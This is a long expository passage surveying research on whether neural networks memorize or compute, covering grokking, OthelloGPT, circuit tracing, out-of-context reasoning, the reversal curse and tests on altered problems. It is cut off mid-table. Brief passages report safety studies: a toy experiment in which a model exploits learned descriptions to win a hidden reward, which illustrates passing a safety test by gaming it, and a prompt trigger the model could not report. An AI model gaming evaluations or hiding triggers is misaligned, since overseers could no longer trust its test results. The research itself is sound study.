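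The structure of a problem matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and found that the models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of operations. But the models remained weak on expressions such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)), where most of the calculation is on the right. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the 50 before it has worked out the rest.

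Problems that need a new kind of method were harder still. In *OMEGA*, a model's accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a different strategy from those it was trained on. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes models trained by reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training, they solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. They still scored near zero when the objects had to move in a qualitatively new way, such as repeating a path exactly. The coverage claim predicts this pattern. However, both studies date from 2025, and a model's failure to find a new method after one training run does not show that a stronger model or a longer run would also fail.

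## Inspecting networks for stored answers and learned procedures

A network that passes a test on withheld problems may have learned a rule, or it may have learned a set of shortcuts that happen to work on the test. Researchers can sometimes tell which by examining the network's parameters and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but working out what they represent is hard.

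Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from a network's activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing or deleting some of the activations and checking how the answer changes. They can also trace a circuit by mapping the parts of the network that contribute to an answer and the connections between them.

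Interventions are especially useful for telling a lookup table from a computation. If a network calculates in steps, replacing one intermediate result with another should produce the answer that follows from the new result. A table that goes straight from question to answer has no intermediate results to replace.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 4 + 11 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations like this and withheld part of each table. They gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In one experiment, on division modulo 97, a network trained on half the table solved those problems almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on the withheld half.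 The researchers called this late improvement "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

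cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The method is easy to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 4 becomes 120° and 11 becomes 330°, and the identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(0.866) − (0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sine of the sum = (0.866)(0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

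With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart. The network used five circles at once, which widens the gap. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn on one circle and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

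Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. They also used these deletions to follow the network through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorized the training pairs without using the circles. The circular method took shape over the next 8,000 passes, although accuracy on withheld pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose sharply only when the memorized answers faded, which happened because the training program steadily shrinks parameters that do little to reduce the error. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a store of answers and a method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two families of circuits in one network, one for memorizing and one for generalizing.

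The shallow recombination claim is false of the finished network. Its training data contained only sums and no trigonometry, so a network can develop a method that none of its examples describes. This does not refute the no-new-ideas claim, because people have known the trigonometric identities it uses for centuries. It also does not test the coverage claim, because the withheld pairs were too similar to the training pairs. Training does not always produce a method. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks only memorized their training examples, even with 95% of the table and as much training as the researchers allowed.

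### A game board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as A4 or H6. The data included no description of the board or the rules. On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorized games.

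A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for a single square. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not affected the predictions. The edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 mistakes per position. No game in the training data could have contained those positions, so the network was computing its moves from an internal record of the board.

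The network's record of the board later turned out to be simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the network labels discs "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than "black" or "white". With those labels, a much simpler probe can read the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this probe is more than 99% accurate from the fourth of the network's eight layers onwards.

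Researchers still dispute how the network keeps this record. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argued that the network uses many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The report also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. For about three-quarters of these patterns, it found single neurons in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly.

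One reader replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a network did them all at once, they could look like unrelated rules even if a short recipe generated every one. Another reader pointed out that updating the board move by move can take 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot use that obvious method. These are good objections, and the report did not rule out a single algorithm. Still, a person needs only one rule for trapping discs, and this network seems to have learned it separately for each part of the board. That is closer to shallow recombination than the circular method is, although the local rules do work on boards that are new to the network.

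Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks apply such a record to new tasks. They fine-tuned Othello networks on small sets of examples in which the right output depended only on the board. The networks tended to generalize according to which moves were legal rather than the board itself. In a second experiment, a network learned to predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each set of data.

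Both sets of findings can be true. Li and colleagues' edits show that the network uses its board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues' results show that the network does not automatically use the board for anything else. The planetary result does not rule out a general method, because Kepler had one and predicted orbits without knowing about forces. But it is a reason not to infer from accurate predictions that a network has found the underlying law.

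### Tracing answers in language models

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers applied a similar approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

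In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the state as an intermediate result. They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so both recall and inference contributed to the answer. The two facts involved, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, are common in ordinary text. Whether a model can link facts it has learned only from separate fine-tuning documents is a harder question.

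Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the total was near 92. Another used what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is not the method they had observed inside it.

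The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. It helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A template for answering sums would not help with a citation, so this is some of the best evidence that the model had learned a reusable operation.

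A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded that language models do arithmetic "using neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They examined four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others depended on whether a number was even or on its remainder after division. The model gave the correct answer, 158, because many such rules raised its probability.

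The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into recognizable types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The models still solved many of these problems because other rules also applied. When a model got a problem wrong, many rules usually applied, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

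The two accounts are more alike than they sound, because in both, some parts of the network narrow down the size of the answer and others fix a property such as its last digit. Together, rules like these can identify an answer the model has never stored. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, which allow only about 500,000 different sums. That is too few to rule out memorized answers by counting alone, but inspecting the network did rule them out. The shallow recombination claim is partly right about this kind of arithmetic, because the model memorizes the separate rules and none of them is a method of addition. The claim is wrong if it means the model can only return stored answers.

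Both studies also looked at answers that models gave without writing out their steps. A model that writes out its steps can combine small sums into a longer method, which would explain why GPT-5 multiplies long numbers well only when it reasons at length.

### Weights for reciting and weights for reasoning

If recall and reasoning depend on different parameters, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters shift slightly in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is low for parameters that store a single passage, because shifting them greatly increases the error on that passage but barely affects other text. The average is high for mechanisms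 that many texts rely on. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers.

The edited model could recite only 3.4% of the training passages it had memorized, down from 99.9%. Its other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
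| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

If the model had done logical reasoning by reciting memorized passages, the edit would have ruined that ability. The result is weaker evidence against shallow recombination, because the edit would also leave a widely used template intact.

Arithmetic fell between the two extremes. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the original model had memorized such sums or had worked them out with precise, narrowly used parts of the network. Nikankin and colleagues' rules would fit the second explanation. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

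Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found signs of a similar division in a wider range of models, covering 20 open models from six families. When they added random noise to the activations, the models recovered less well on memorized passages than on other text. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, was important for reciting most kinds of text, but their locations differed between families. Stored text and more general mechanisms thus occur in the same network, partly in different places, and a single answer can draw on both, as the Dallas example shows.

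### How far small networks are a guide to large ones

Nanda and colleagues' network had one layer and one task, and understanding it still took a great deal of manual work. It proves that ordinary training can produce an exact general method, but not that language models add the same way. Nikankin and colleagues note that other researchers had found similar wave-like features in language models, but regard these as only part of the mechanism.

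More than one kind of network can learn the circular method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that answers by producing an image. But small networks do not always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums.

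Networks do not have to memorize before they generalize. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, saw the reverse of the usual order when they trained small transformers on artificial languages. At first the networks improved equally on familiar sentences and on new ones that followed the same grammar. After much longer training, the larger networks began to favour the exact sentences they had seen and got worse at the new ones.

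The Othello results have held up better across models. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a network built to win games and then the strongest neural chess program. They found that it represents good future moves internally and relies on them in some positions (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). A look-ahead procedure can therefore develop in a large and useful network, though this one only plays chess.

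The evidence for language models is patchier. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Such cases can prove that a model sometimes computes an answer, but not how often. Both they and Nikankin and colleagues examined models from 2024 or earlier that gave short answers, so it remains uncertain how much current models' long written reasoning depends on general procedures rather than recall.

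## Fine-tuning experiments on inferring what no document states

When a model links Dallas to Austin, it could be drawing on pretraining text that mentions both cities, and nobody can check all of that text. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on documents about invented people, places or functions, then asking a question whose answer follows from the documents but appears in none of them. The model usually has to answer without a chain of thought. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the facts are not in the model's context, which is its prompt.

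### A chatbot known only from descriptions

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training documents included no examples of these chatbots answering questions. The researchers then asked the model a question in English and told it to answer as Pangolin would. To succeed, the model had to act on the description by answering in German.

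Training on 300 copies of each description did not work. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was at most 6%, compared with 2% for a model without the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic grading. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the largest GPT-3 model reached 17%. Even small models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them. The best model scored 9% on a harder version, in which some documents stated that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant.

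The researchers worried that a model might be trained on descriptions of a safety test and later use them to pass it. They built a toy version of this with reinforcement learning. The model could earn up to 1 point for writing a positive film review and 10 points for replying in German, though the prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model trained on documents that included descriptions of Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same documents without those descriptions never found the larger reward. The descriptions changed what the model tried, although GPT-3 and similar models could already write German.

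### A city known only by its distances

In the chatbot experiment, one or two documents stated everything the model needed. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that its documents only hinted at. The motive was also safety, because if developers deleted a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might still piece it together from hints in other documents, which would limit what data filtering can achieve.

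The researchers gave five real cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and compass directions from known cities. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance only places the city on a circle around Sydney, and this one is roughly right for London and Brussels as well as Paris. A second distance narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is normally enough to tell which point is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to published figures.

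After fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 such documents for each city, the researchers asked it which city each code name stood for. It was right 56% of the time on average. For comparison, they measured how often it gave the same answer when asked about a randomly chosen code name. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five cities would score 20%. The researchers also offered the model a choice of foods from the right country and its neighbours, and it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. The model had to infer the country from the code name and then the food from the country, and no fine-tuning document mentioned food.

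In another task, each document reported the result of flipping a named coin, and the model had to learn how often the coin landed heads. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes a lot of flips. The standard deviation of a single flip is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.458 for the first coin and 0.400 for the second. To be right 90% of the time about either coin, an observer needs roughly

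*n* ≈ (1.28 × (0.458 + 0.400) / 0.1)² ≈ 121 flips

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 10% of a normal distribution on one side. The researchers' own figure is 122. The models' answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin gave the 80% answer a higher probability than models trained on the other coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

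A third task used 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. Most of the documents showed one input and its output. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could correctly define most of the simple functions in code. It also did well on additions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, where it was less likely to be recalling familiar examples. It struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

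The model might have remembered many of its training documents and worked out the answer only when asked. To check this, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt and again required an immediate answer. GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after fine-tuning. If it could not draw the conclusion with the documents in the prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from memory, so the inference probably took place during fine-tuning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the two were compared. The researchers still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety.

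### Tendencies that models can report

Training examples can also imply facts about the model's own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the city task, because in both the model infers a common pattern from many observations. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models fine-tuned to take or avoid risks could report which tendency they had acquired, although no training document had described it.

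Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report exact preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character gave random weights, from −100 to 100, to five features of the options, such as ceiling height. The character chose the option with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + *w*₃*o*₃ + *w*₄*o*₄ + *w*₅*o*₅

Here *o* is the value of a feature and *w* its weight. The model saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, how heavily it would weigh each feature when choosing as Macbeth. The weights it reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights its choices implied, accounting for about 29% of the variation in those weights. For GPT-4o without the fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about flats does not explain the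 result.

The model reported quantities that no document contained. When the researchers also trained it to report the weights of half the characters, the correlation for the others rose to 0.74. This may not be self-knowledge in any strong sense, since the model could have inferred Macbeth's tastes from his choices, as it might infer a function from its outputs. Plunkett and colleagues do not say whether the models really introspected.

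Later studies have been less favourable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) says that models without special training are unreliable at describing their learned behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own answers barely improved their descriptions of their general tendencies. Scores for these descriptions rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model.

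### A single added direction

Some of these inferences have a surprisingly simple mechanism. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city, function and risk experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025. They left the original parameters fixed and trained a small add-on to one layer. In most cases, the add-on changed the model's activations in almost the same direction whatever the text was about, even for a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. Its effect was roughly

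new activations = old activations + α**v**

where **v** is a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and α is its strength. Adding the vector to the original model, without the rest of the add-on, often produced the same kind of generalization. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words that the vector favoured most included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

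Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives the model a representation of caution that influences both its choices and its words. Training on cautious choices moves the activations towards this representation, so the model's description of itself changes too. In the city task, they added a vector only where the code name appeared, which could make the model treat it as a real city's name. The explanation is incomplete, because the learned vectors were very unlike the difference between the activations for a real name and for its code name.

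The replication also had failures. When the researchers trained add-ons to every layer, Gemma learned its training task but almost never identified the city or described the function. In another experiment, a trigger in the prompt switched the model from safe choices to risky ones. The model followed the trigger almost perfectly but could not reliably report that it had a trigger.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a single trained vector could also replace fine-tuning for other tendencies. One was writing insecure code, and training a model to do this can also cause emergent misalignment. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 described this tendency correctly 85% of the time after fine-tuning, and 87% of the time when the researchers added a vector instead. The vectors for risk-taking and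 insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other gave correct descriptions only 10–22% of the time. This suggests that the models had no general ability to observe themselves. A general push towards words about risk would also be enough to answer some of the questions, such as whether the model preferred "risk or safety".

### Facts that work in only one direction

A steering vector draws on something the model already represents, but an arbitrary link between two new names has to be learned from nothing, and models often learn it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with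 the name.

They also trained the model on statements in which the name came before the description. When the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Using larger models, adding paraphrases and including examples of other facts in both orders did not help. Yet models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure comes from what they learn by training on the statement rather than from an inability to make the inference.

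The same pattern appeared with real people. In a test covering 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, even counting the best of ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. The same imbalance appeared in models that had not been trained to avoid discussing private individuals, as GPT-4 might have been.

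Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to make B more probable after A, but does not make A more probable after B, even though "A is B" and "B is A" are logically equivalent. Treutlein and colleagues' models could work out a learned function's input from its output, although they had been trained only on the other order. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned in pretraining how to reverse an addition or a multiplication. There is no such rule for getting from a composer's name to the title of a work.

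Changing the training task can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, had about 80% accuracy on one such test, while Llama had 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

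The problem persists in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3 4B still scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning, although its training had shown many other facts in both orders. A version also trained to restore hidden words reached 45% on invented celebrities, but accuracy returned to zero if that training never required the model to supply the entity the test asked for. Inside the successful model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely connected than two unrelated facts. The model had apparently stored the reverse as a second association instead of inferring it from the first, much as the shallow recombination claim would predict.

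### Two facts learned apart

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models could combine two invented facts without writing any reasoning. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

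All four models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the test when they could write out the intermediate name, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) likewise found that several open models struggled to combine facts from training but could easily combine facts given in the prompt.

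Balesni and colleagues first considered whether the facts were stored in the wrong order across the model's layers. When a model answers immediately, it runs through its layers once, so it cannot use the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. If each fact were equally likely to be in any layer, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. They trained the first facts into the earlier layers and the second facts into the later ones, but the models still failed.

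Their preferred explanation is that the model learns to produce the name "Hay" as an answer to a question about Russ, and separately learns to use the name to look up a birthplace. The activations that lead the model to write "Hay" may not be the ones that let it look up facts about Hay. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads it as part of its input.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 63 kinds of question, the model was right about 20% of the time. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% (0.99 × 0.65) if it had always combined the facts it knew.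 It therefore made the connection in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. The real fact may have helped because pretraining had probably taught the model to use "Scala" both as an answer and as a starting point, but Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

Newer models are much better at combining real facts. In the blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (radon, since Tesla died at 86). When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while the older Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, but because the facts are real, nobody can be sure that the training data did not link them.

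*Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) suggests that the ability develops late in pretraining. Models that could give a person's birth year in one step with almost perfect accuracy usually failed when they had to find it through a second person. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

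### What the results mean for the four claims

Copying from training data cannot explain the successful answers. The researchers chose the code numbers at random, so no training document stated that City 50337 was Paris.

The shallow recombination claim does not explain these results either, because no arrangement of statements about distances contains the word "Paris". To choose the right concept, the model had to combine evidence from many noisy measurements, which is estimation rather than splicing. This holds even if, as a defender could argue, fine-tuning only attached a new label to a concept the model already had, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. The claim describes the failures better. Models often store arbitrary new facts as separate one-way associations, and cannot combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step.

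Whether the results count against the coverage claim depends on which training data are included. Models fine-tuned on statements about distance could answer questions about food, so a model can use what it learns in fine-tuning well beyond the form in which it learned it. But pretraining included plenty of text about Paris and its food, and many definitions of simple functions, so the questions were not clearly out of distribution for the training data as a whole. The experiments do not test the no-new-ideas claim, because every correct answer was a city, a number, a function or a tendency that people already knew how to describe.

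Models can infer facts that no fine-tuning document states, but they do so unreliably, and their success depends on details such as the number of paraphrases and which layers the researchers train. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the replications on newer ones used fairly small open models. Greenblatt's results suggest that the strongest current models would do better, but his questions used facts from pretraining, so the results do not show whether those models could combine two invented facts learned separately in fine-tuning.

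## Testing released models on altered and unseen problems

Most people can't choose or see the training data of the models they use. They can still test the coverage claim, that models succeed only on problems close to ones in that data. They can alter familiar problems so that the remembered answers are wrong, then measure how far the model's score falls. They can also give the model problems whose answers nobody has published.

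### Changing a familiar problem

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict text should do best on tasks and answers that are common in text. One of their tests used ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is popular online because applying it twice restores the message. A shift of two, which turns "stay" into "uvca", is no harder but much rarer, and GPT-4 was far worse at decoding it. Even with the popular shift, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. A program that followed the rule would do equally well on both. The later o1 model did much better on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

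The same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where 45 + 37 is 83 because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9, but it still got some of the base-9 sums right. Those correct answers matter as much as the drop, because a model that only recalled ordinary sums would have answered 82 to 45 + 37, and would have been wrong wherever the two bases give different answers.

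For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, while some small models lost several percentage points. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5 percentage points for an early version of o1. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

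All these models are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on easy new questions, some of which require manipulating symbols by an arbitrary rule. The models averaged 98% on the arithmetic and rule-following questions. This suggests that the weakness with ciphers and number bases has mostly gone, although the study did not compare common tasks with rare ones.

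A physics test from October 2026 comes closer to that comparison. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 63 derivations from published papers and 43 problems with changed theoretical conditions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published derivations and from 19% to 74% on the changed problems. The best score was higher on the changed problems, but the two sets contain different problems and may not be equally hard.

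Rewording a question is a milder change. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from a public multiple-choice test, and the average accuracy of six older models fell by 5 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the testing.

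### Making a puzzle longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Apple researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and giving them the solution method did not help.

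Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a full answer for the largest puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits. This is true of 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, but not of ten, which need only 1,023. A better objection was that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to produce the moves for 15 disks. But that program is in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence that a model can work out a method.

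As with long sums, occasional errors in single moves could explain the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve a ten-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts (0.999^1023) and a twelve-disk puzzle in under 2%. Later work supports this explanation in part. In July 2025, Spanish researchers found that models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could answer in stages, but solved river crossings with over 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable puzzles. In November 2025, another group split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each one, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The designers had supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a model can carry out a method reliably but doesn't show whether it could find the method itself.

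### Chess positions that nobody has played

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players to estimate how familiar a chess position would be to a model. They prepared 500 familiar, 500 intermediate and 500 unfamiliar positions. The familiar positions had occurred in at least 1,000 of the games. The researchers created the intermediate positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side and discarding any position found in the database. They created the unfamiliar ones by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, subject to basic rules.

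Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. The rules of chess are the same in all three cases, so a player who had learned them should always be able to find a legal move. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
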